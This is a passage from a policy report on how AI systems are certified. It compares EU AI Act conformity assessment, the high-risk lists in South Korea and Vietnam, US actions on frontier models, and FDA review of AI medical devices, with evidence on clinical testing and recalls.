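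A maker can use this opt-out only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements as well as the product requirements. The only standard the European Parliament records so far is on quality management, which is a separate duty under Article 17. Unless the other standards arrive in time, makers who hoped to assess their own products will have to use a notified body.

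A certificate under the AI Act lasts up to five years for products and up to four for Annex III uses. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whether or not an outside assessor did the first one. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is more flexible than TÜV AUSTRIA's rule that a certified model must not change, but the provider has to predict how its system will develop.

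### Two functions in one lift

Suppose a lift manufacturer trains two AI systems. One uses a camera to detect anyone standing in the doorway and reopens the doors if somebody is there. The other predicts where people will call the lift and parks empty cars on those floors, which saves electricity.

Both are parts of a lift, a Section A product that needs a notified body's involvement before it enters service. The door system is meant to prevent injury, so it is a safety component and therefore high-risk. It would still be high-risk if the provider advertised it as a way to speed up boarding. The Commission's examples include AI that controls door timing and detects obstacles, which the provider may intend only for efficient operation but which could injure someone if it malfunctioned. From August 2028, a notified body assessing a new lift model with this system will have to cover the AI requirements,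 including the training data and the test results.

The lift's parking system has no safety function, and its failure would cause longer waits and a larger electricity bill. Annex III doesn't list it either, so it is not high-risk. The notified body still assesses the lift, but nobody has to show that the parking software was trained on representative data.

Suppose the engineers let the parking software adjust the lift's acceleration to save more energy. Its purpose would be the same, but it would become a safety component if a fault could throw passengers off balance. The manufacturer could perhaps avoid that classification by adding a conventional limiter that blocks every dangerous command. The Commission treats the system's architecture and the effects of its failures as the key evidence when deciding whether it is a safety component, so manufacturers have a reason to keep AI away from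 dangerous functions or build ordinary safeguards around it. That could make products safer without any assessment of the AI itself.

In a car, lane assistance would be high-risk and a function that only saves fuel would not, for the same reason. But cars are in Section B, so lane assistance would still go through vehicle type approval, under whatever AI rules vehicle law contained at the time.

### The domains compared

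The dates below, from the Official Journal text of the omnibus, are when the AI requirements start to apply. Many of these products already need approval under their own laws.

| Domain | Legal route | Assessor | AI requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Article 6(1), Section A | Notified body, where device law requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| Lifts | Article 6(1), Section A | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |
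| Toys | Article 6(1), Section A | Notified body, or the maker if standards cover both the toy and the AI | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Article 6(1), Section B | Type-approval authority | When vehicle law includes them |
| Trains | Article 6(1), Section B | Existing rail approval bodies | When rail law includes them |
| Aircraft | Aviation law; Section B for drones | Existing aviation authorities | When aviation rules include them |
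| Machinery | Article 6(1), Section B | Notified body or maker, depending on the machine | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Biometrics | Annex III, point 1 | Notified body, or the provider if it fully applies standards; a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Road traffic control, water, gas, heating and electricity | Annex III, point 2 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
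| Education and employment | Annex III, points 3 and 4 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Public benefits and emergency triage | Annex III, point 5 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Police, borders, courts and elections | Annex III, points 6 to 8 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |

An AI system's sector is a poor guide to who must assess it. In one hospital, a notified body may have to assess the software that reads X-rays, while the provider alone assesses the software that decides who is eligible for treatment. Triage software could fall under either arrangement. If it is also a medical device in Section A, the omnibus gives priority to the procedure in device law. In road transport, an authority approves the car, but the maker of the AI that controls the traffic lights assesses its own system.

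The forecast fits public services worst. Their AI is classed as high-risk and has an earlier compliance deadline than medical AI, but the rules that take effect then don't require an outside assessor.

### Later dates and lighter duties

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The omnibus postponed both sets of rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

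The new requirements apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under recital 39, a single unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the lift manufacturer sells its first AI-controlled doors in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The lift itself would still need its usual approval. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

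The Commission has a new power to limit AI Act duties that product law already covers, but only for products in Section A. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will limit, and for which systems. A medical device company, for example, might be able to follow device law's rules on risk management instead of the AI Act's. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 43, so any requirement to use a notified body remains.

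Medical devices could still be moved to Section B, as machinery was. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that the reform of device law might take them out of the AI Act altogether. If devices did move, device law would still determine which of them need a notified body, but the AI requirements would depend on what legislators or the Commission added to that law.

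## Laws outside the EU: the domains they name

Comparing AI laws across countries with very different regulators partly tests whether danger decides which uses need certification. South Korea and Vietnam list risky uses, as the EU does. South Korea encourages certification for them, while Vietnam requires it for a few. China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no comparable list and mostly leave AI in products to those products' existing regulators.

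### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI. The act, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines a system as high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed area. The ten listed areas are energy, drinking water, health services, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometrics in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of school pupils. A presidential decree can add more.

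This double condition resembles the one in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper. Software that looks for tumours on X-rays would meet it, but a hospital's appointment scheduler probably wouldn't.

Operators must first assess whether their AI qualifies as high-impact (Cooley, 2026). If it does, they have to plan how to explain its results, protect users, keep humans in charge and retain documents that verify their safety measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). None of this involves an outside assessor. Under Article 30 of the act, operators need only try to obtain certification before they offer high-impact AI. The article also directs public bodies to favour certified products, so a certificate is worth more than an ordinary voluntary label to a company that sells to state hospitals.

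Eight of the ten areas refer to an existing Korean statute, such as the Energy Act or the Traffic Safety Act. This could be because AI rules follow existing regulators, or just because legislators found it convenient to reuse existing definitions, such as that of "medical device".

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 13 requires every high-risk system to have a conformity assessment before use (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, government translation). Providers can assess most systems themselves or hire an assessor, but the prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from an outside organisation.

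The prime minister's list has been in force since 15 August 2026 and contains 46 systems, 31 of them in transport. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an English translation, marks only six for compulsory certification:

- Software that makes the final decision on who receives support under policies for ethnic minorities.
- Software that stops or recovers benefits on suspicion of fraud before anyone has verified the suspicion.
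- Software that orders the distribution of public funds.
- Software that infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can act on it.
- Surgical robots that treat a patient without a clinician confirming each adjustment.
- Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

The first four come under "ethnic affairs and religion", so they may not cover ordinary welfare programmes. They are still decisions by public authorities, and EU law generally lets providers assess their own software for such decisions. All 31 transport systems qualify for self-assessment, including AI that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval.

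Existing regulation might explain that order, which danger to life can't. The list excludes conventional autopilots and collision-avoidance systems that already had type certification, so aviation authorities evidently check some of this equipment. Perhaps Vietnam saw less need for a second certificate in aviation. But medical devices also have their own regulator, and one kind of surgical robot still needs a certificate under the AI law.

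The large number of transport entries is also poor evidence of danger. Twenty-five of the 31 concern aircraft or airports, and boarding gate assignment has an entry, as does collision avoidance. Another entry covers licensing decisions within the Ministry of Construction's responsibilities. These entries suggest that individual ministries drafted their own parts of the list, some in much more detail than others.

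Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the high-risk duties apply only to listed systems, and that many entries cover only systems whose output no human meaningfully reviews. An office could therefore avoid certification by having an official approve each decision to stop a payment. Under the EU's rule on profiling, such approval would not exempt a system from high-risk status.

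Vietnam's list does not include the X-ray software, because both healthcare entries concern surgery. Article 6 of the law nevertheless names healthcare as a sector that needs stricter risk management. The two surgical entries also overlap. A fully autonomous surgical robot seems to fit both, and one of them allows self-assessment.

Nobody can yet judge how the system works in practice. The law firm VCI Legal says it is unclear which organisations may carry out the assessments. Systems that were already running have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

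### Countries that leave products to existing regulators

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures mainly cover the content these services provide, so the duty doesn't depend on whether a service is for healthcare or transport. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance and cooperation, with no compulsory certification or fines. The British government's 2023 white paper on AI gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors, though a separate act requires authorisation for driverless vehicles.

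The United States has no federal statute that lists high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software that counts as a device, as it does other medical devices.

The table compares general AI laws and policies. Product laws may require more.

| Country | Healthcare | Transport | Industrial machinery | Energy | Public services | General-purpose models |
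|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Listed; certification encouraged | Listed; certification encouraged | Not listed | Listed; certification encouraged | Listed; certification encouraged | Safety duties above a computing threshold |
| Vietnam | Surgery only; certification for one of two entries | 31 entries; self-assessment allowed | Not listed | Only at aviation facilities; self-assessment allowed | Certification for some decisions in ethnic and religious affairs | Covered only as part of a system |
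| China | No list | No list | No list | No list | No list | Security assessment and filing for some public services |
| Japan | No list | No list | No list | No list | No list | Guidance |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | No approval required |
| United States | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | No general certification rule | Government access and restrictions in 2026; approval bills pending |

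Healthcare and transport appear on both lists, but neither law requires certification throughout either domain. Factory machines are on neither list, so these two AI laws don't support the forecast that industrial automation will be among the first domains to need certification, though ordinary machine-safety law can still apply to those machines.

### How much the lists owe to the EU

Agreement between countries means less if one copied from another. If Vietnam's drafters took healthcare from the EU's list, for example, the two laws reflect a single judgement.

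The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia finds in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the AI Act. Like the AI Act, Vietnam's law distinguishes providers from deployers and requires risk management, data governance, technical files and human oversight for high-risk systems. Its definition of an AI system is also very close to the EU's, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because both resemble an earlier definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

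Vietnam's list of uses is much less similar to the EU's. It includes exam scoring, as the EU's does, but leaves out hiring and adds high-value bank transfers and dozens of airport functions. Drafters can't have copied those additions from Annex III. Vietnam also seems to have made its own choice of which systems need an outside certificate, and that choice fits the forecast badly.

South Korea's list of high-impact uses of AI has a lot in common with Annex III of the EU's AI Act, including hiring, lending, education and public services, but the Korean law doesn't require conformity assessment. The Asia Business Daily calls South Korea's regulation of high-impact AI similar in nature to the EU's act, though vaguer in scope. ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, argues that the Korean law is not an offshoot of the EU's, which seems right at least on certification.

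It is harder to tell where South Korea's choice of domains came from. Its list includes medical devices and trains, which the EU covers through product law rather than Annex III, so it wasn't copied from Annex III alone. The list leaves out factory machines. South Korea may have chosen these domains independently, or it may have drawn on the Commission's White Paper, whose example sectors also left out factory machines.

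### Approval for the most capable models

General-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and do many other jobs, are the strongest challenge to the forecast that healthcare, transport and industrial automation will need certification first. Just Security reports that in spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May, President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

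The order Trump signed in June was officially voluntary. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, then design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

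The government restricted two companies' models within weeks anyway. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The complaint isn't just partisan, since the first think tank leans right and the second leans left.

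The government has not published the framework, and Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. This makes it a poor example of certification, which depends on stated requirements that an applicant can try to meet.

These events seem to be good evidence that danger can lead to controls even where no product regulator exists, but institutions still shaped the response, because the Commerce Department relied on an existing power, export control. Danger also may not have been the real motive. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military use.

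Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also voluntarily pledged to the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require advanced models to be approved before release, with independent organisations doing the checks. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal deployment, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. None has become law.

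### A model and its uses

Someone who certifies a use, such as tumour detection, can define the task and the conditions and test the system against them. A general-purpose model has no single task or population to sample from, so its reviewer instead searches for dangerous things someone might get it to do, such as breaking into computer networks. If the reviewer finds none, the model may be incapable of them, or the reviewer may not have searched hard enough.

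Suppose a company builds its X-ray reader on a model that the US government has approved after a cyber test. The approval doesn't show whether the reader misses tumours, so the reader still needs whatever check device law requires. Likewise, an assessor who certifies the reader has no reason to test whether the model could help criminals attack the hospital's network. Vietnam similarly distinguishes models from systems. Its implementing decree classifies systems and covers a model only as a component of one, according to index.vn.

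Refusing to certify a general-purpose model also affects more people than refusing to certify a product with a single use. If an X-ray reader fails certification, the hospital can buy another one. If a government blocks a general-purpose model, programmers, teachers and hospitals all lose it at once, including those whose uses were harmless. Blocking a dangerous model could also do more good, because one release can reach millions of people.

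General-purpose models weaken the broader claim that healthcare, transport and industrial automation come first for AI as a whole, though they are consistent with a forecast about uses. In healthcare, a machine-learning device was authorised in 2018, years before the American restrictions on models. But the EU's new AI requirements for medical devices and machinery aren't due until August 2028, more than two years after those restrictions. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, a month before the EU's requirements.

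## Healthcare: what the registers of approved devices show

Healthcare regulators have probably been approving individual AI products for longer than regulators in any other domain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists authorised AI devices going back to 1995, long before anyone drafted a general AI law. The forecast that AI will need formal certification has already come true for much of medical AI. It is still uncertain how demanding the check is and whether it makes the products safer.

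### How the FDA authorises a device

Most AI devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, named after a section of the US device statute. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A company selling the X-ray reader would compare it with an authorised tumour detector.

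A new device is therefore judged against an earlier product rather than a fixed level of quality. A tool that finds 89% of tumours might count as equivalent to one that finds 90%, and a later tool that finds 88% might then count as equivalent to the 89% one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next in this way. A company can even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

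If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request, in which it must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own rules, and competitors can use the first device as their predicate. The screening device authorised in 2018, the first allowed to make decisions on its own, took this route. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes a later case. In June 2026 the FDA formally classified a type of software that takes measurements from medical images, and later makers of such software can file a 510(k).

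The strictest route, premarket approval, applies to the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Very few AI products have needed it.

### Rule 11 and the notified body

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for devices. Its 2017 medical device regulation sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software to them. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is also class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software, such as an app that calculates fertile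 days for a couple trying to conceive, is class I.

Makers of class I software generally assess it themselves. Software in any higher class must be assessed by a notified body, and that includes the X-ray reader, which is probably class IIb or III. The notified body audits the maker's quality management system and judges whether the clinical evidence supports the maker's claims. It examines the technical documentation of every class III device, but for most class IIa and IIb products it examines only a sample from the maker's range. It audits the maker again at least once a year and must visit unannounced at least once every five years.

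In the EU, a maker chooses and pays its notified body, whereas in the US it has to satisfy a public authority. But the EU doesn't let a maker rely on equivalence to an older product as readily as the American 510(k) route does. It's hard to say which system is stricter in practice because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices that carry the CE mark. For that reason, nearly all the evidence below is American.

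### The American list

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices made by the end of 2025. They grouped the authorisations by period, type of manufacturer and responsible FDA panel, which indicates the medical specialty. Of the total, 1,376 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route, 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. The FDA authorised about two AI devices a year up to 2015 and 331 in 2025.

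| Specialty | 1995–2015 | 2016–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 15 (35.7%) | 118 (62.1%) | 347 (85.5%) | 614 (77.5%) |
| Cardiovascular | 4 | 36 | 34 | 62 |
| Neurology | 2 | 12 | 6 | 45 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 0 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Anaesthesiology | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| All others | 18 | 21 | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 42 | 190 | 406 | 792 |

Radiology's share of authorisations fell by about eight percentage points in the latest period, probably not by chance. Radiology authorisations still rose by three quarters, but those in all other specialties combined tripled, from 59 to 178. No specialty outside radiology shows a statistically significant upward trend over the 30 years, so it is too early to say which of them will follow radiology.

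The list had grown to 1,614 entries by its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total. The count for the end of 2025 has also risen, from Lee and Youn's 1,430 to 1,451. Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March 2026, and the difference is probably due to an FDA update three days later, which MedTech Dive records.

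### Why radiology leads

Lee and Youn suggest several reasons, though they didn't measure them. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for medical images in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most other specialties had comparable data. Finding a lesion on a scan is also a well-defined task, and companies that already sold scanners could add AI to them.

Radiology's head start in data seems to explain its large share of AI devices better than the scanner companies do, since the data helped both start-ups and large established manufacturers. It also made radiology software easier to test. The scanner companies can't be the main reason, because start-ups produced 666 of the 1,094 radiology devices. Radiology made up 93% of the AI devices from large established manufacturers and 72% of those from start-ups, but there were far more start-ups.

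Danger and existing regulation help explain which products need approval, but the number approved in each specialty depends more on what companies can build and sell. A mistake in anaesthesia can kill within minutes, and device law already covered the specialty, yet only 26 of the 1,430 authorisations were in anaesthesiology.

### What the list leaves out

The FDA finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions or by checking the product's classification. If a company describes its product only as "image analysis software", the FDA may miss it. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, devices without a published summary are not added until a later update.

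Each row is one authorisation, so an updated version of the same product can add a second row. A row does not show that any hospital uses the device. The list omits failed applications and clinical software that was never submitted to the FDA.

The last gap matters most for patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in more than half of US hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside evaluation that found it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The model had never been through FDA clearance, although they present its failure as a consequence of weak validation among cleared devices. It is better evidence of what can happen when hospitals adopt a tool without an outside check, but one failure can't show that a check would have prevented it.

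### What clearance rests on

Windecker and colleagues read the public documents for 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218, and didn't mention the matter for the remaining 180.

Of the 903 devices, 53 (about 6%) had a study that the documents identified as prospective, meaning that researchers planned it before collecting the data. Twelve of those studies assigned patients or readers at random. Another 193 devices had retrospective studies, which use existing records, and for 259 the documents didn't give the design. Results by age were available for 117 of the 505 devices with a study, and results by sex for 145, so a hospital usually can't find out from the FDA's website whether a tumour detector works as well for women as for men.

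Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter test by looking for evidence that patients fared better. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices listed by December 2025 to a registered clinical trial. Most of those trials measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and 25 of the 34 had 500 participants or fewer. Only three had a main outcome that patients would experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

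These counts are minimums. The researchers identified trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they missed unlinked trials, unregistered studies and companies' private tests. They describe all 34 trials as prospective in the text, but list four as retrospective in their table. Lee and Youn mention randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more precancerous growths during colonoscopy, so some product types have had serious testing, though finding more growths does not yet prove that fewer people die.

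The missing trials matter less for claims about accuracy than for claims about benefit to patients. A retrospective study can measure whether software finds tumours on scans, and the sample-size calculation above suggests that a few hundred ill patients may be enough. It can't show whether radiologists trust the software too much, or whether finding more tumours leads to better treatment. The 510(k) route generally requires only evidence of accuracy, so most cleared devices may well be accurate without anyone having shown that they help patients.

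### An attempt to skip the check

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. It covered software that detects or diagnoses suspicious findings, and software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, identifies Harrison.ai as the company behind the petition. Under the exemption, manufacturers would largely have assessed for themselves how risky a device was and what monitoring it needed after release.

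The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. It argued that having one cleared device does not prove that a company can develop the next. It also rejected the idea that radiologists would readily notice a fault. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software has raised a false alarm.

The refusal includes rare evidence of what an outside check catches. The FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of shortcomings in the company's performance testing or results. Many of these companies had already obtained clearance for a similar product.

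This suggests that experienced companies often submit inadequate tests and can fix the problem when a reviewer refuses to accept them. But the FDA was defending its own powers, and it wrote about only one product type. A hold may also concern a missing analysis rather than a dangerous device. Measuring how many patients the reviews protected would require comparing the first submissions with the final ones, and most of those files are not public.

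### Recalls

Recalls are the most visible sign of problems with a device after clearance. A recalled device does not always have to leave the hospital, because the company may be able to correct it on site, for example with a software update.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which were caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure can mislead because some devices had many recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

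Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for clearance date, specialty and type of company. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from other companies. Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

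Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, went back to Windecker's 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The simple comparison again favours testing:

| Public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Report a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| State that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
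| Don't mention the matter | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this difference disappears after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems after release, Ren and colleagues estimate the probability of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The 95% intervals largely overlap, running from about 1% to 13% and from about 2% to 17%. The study's headline finding is a higher rate of recall where information about clinical studies was missing, but the interval for that rate runs from 0.84 to 3.52 times the usual rate, a range that includes no difference.

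Including hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore concern a faulty cable or an overheating scanner. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. Large listed companies probably sell more of it, so it could account for part of both associations they found.

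A deeper problem with using recalls to measure safety is that somebody has to notice the fault first. A company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than a careless competitor. If software misses one tumour in five, each radiologist may see only a few of the cases and never suspect a pattern. The studies also don't count how many patients each device served, and they have no comparison group of devices that reached the market without review. They give some support for clinical testing before clearance, but they can't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls or that clearance makes devices safer.

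Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. That would at least address the gap in knowledge without delaying the first sale.

### Approving updates in advance

An American company normally needs a new 510(k) to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This discourages companies from improving AI devices, since retraining a model on better data may count as such a change. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future updates together with the original device. The plan describes the updates, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

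Suppose the X-ray company expects hospitals to buy a new model of scanner. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from that scanner and release the update without another application, provided the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fresh sample of 400 patients who have them and does no worse than the old version on existing scanners. If it finds only 87%, the old version stays in use. Using the software to read children's X-rays would be outside the plan and need a separate review.

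Under such a plan, the outside assessor judges a method instead of each finished version. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider planned at the first assessment. The weakness is that the company runs the later tests itself, so the approval is only as reliable as the conditions in the plan. If the plan's only condition were that "performance will remain acceptable", the company would in effect be assessing every update itself.

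Uptake of change control plans is still modest. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI authorisations between April and June 2026, of which 12 referred to such a plan. In the same quarter, 12 clearances came through another route, the "special" 510(k), which covers changes to a company's own device. Some of those changes affected the software's outputs or the patients it was meant for.

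When the FDA refused the radiology petition, it suggested these plans as a way to get some of what the petitioners wanted. Companies that have to predict their updates two years ahead may find the plans less attractive than an exemption.

### Language models

Software built on large language models, which generate text, does not fit this system as well, because a patient can ask it anything and it may word its answer differently each time.

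The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a large language model, UpDoc's software for helping patients manage insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced its 510(k) clearance, dated 23 December 2025, in the FDA's database. UpDoc announced the clearance only in June 2026. The company describes the product as the first cleared software device with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's list has had no reliable label for such models, and in 2025 the agency was asking companies to mention them in their public summaries so that it could identify them in future.

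In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, whose main ideas Lenz (2026) summarises in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA might rate risk by how independently the software acts, from informing people to acting without supervision, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Testing might resemble a doctor's training. The software would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then be evaluated on real patient data or in supervised use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

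Lenz doubts that the agency will readily make that trade, because it has floated the idea before and been reluctant to act on it. She also finds that the paper skips an earlier question, how a developer should specify what such a device must do in the first place. Without that specification, nobody can set a pass mark. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. Patients, care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

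### Software that escapes review

Many language-model tools for doctors may never need clearance. Under a US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or similar patterns.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
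- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that interprets these conditions more generously. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter says the guidance appears to exclude some risk predictions that the FDA would previously have regulated, such as one based on a patient's blood pressure and a blood test result. Lotter warns that a language model could still give a wrong recommendation that the doctor fails to catch.

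Under the first condition, software that finds a shadow on an X-ray needs clearance, but a language model that reads the radiologist's written report of the same shadow and recommends no follow-up might not. An error by either could leave a cancer untreated. In the EU, Rule 11 would probably put both tools in class IIa or above, because both provide information for a medical decision. The danger to the patient is the same in the US and the EU, so the difference in regulation must come from how each legislature defined a device.

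The fourth condition relies heavily on the doctor to review the software's reasoning. A doctor with two minutes per patient may not do so, even if it is possible in principle.

### Should two laws apply to one device?

From August 2028, the X-ray reader will have to meet the AI Act as well as the device regulation, and manufacturers see much of this as double regulation.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's requirements would then apply to them only through device law. The proposal would also end the five-year limit on certificates and rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could fall into class I.

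The two changes to software would reinforce each other. A diagnostic app that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, so in most cases it would also lose its high-risk status, even if devices stayed in Section A.

None of this is law yet. Parliament's health committee backed most of the proposal on 3 December 2026, but the full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

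The industry argues that device law has covered AI for years and already requires risk management, technical documentation, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. In its view, a second set of rules means more paperwork and a second designation for notified bodies, whose capacity is already a concern. It also argues that delays would keep useful devices from patients and that small companies would feel the cost most.

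Patient and consumer groups want to keep duties that device law doesn't spell out, such as those on representative training data and human oversight. An assessor applying only a general safety requirement may not ask how many dark-skinned patients were in the training set. The groups also object to removing these duties before anything equivalent is in place.

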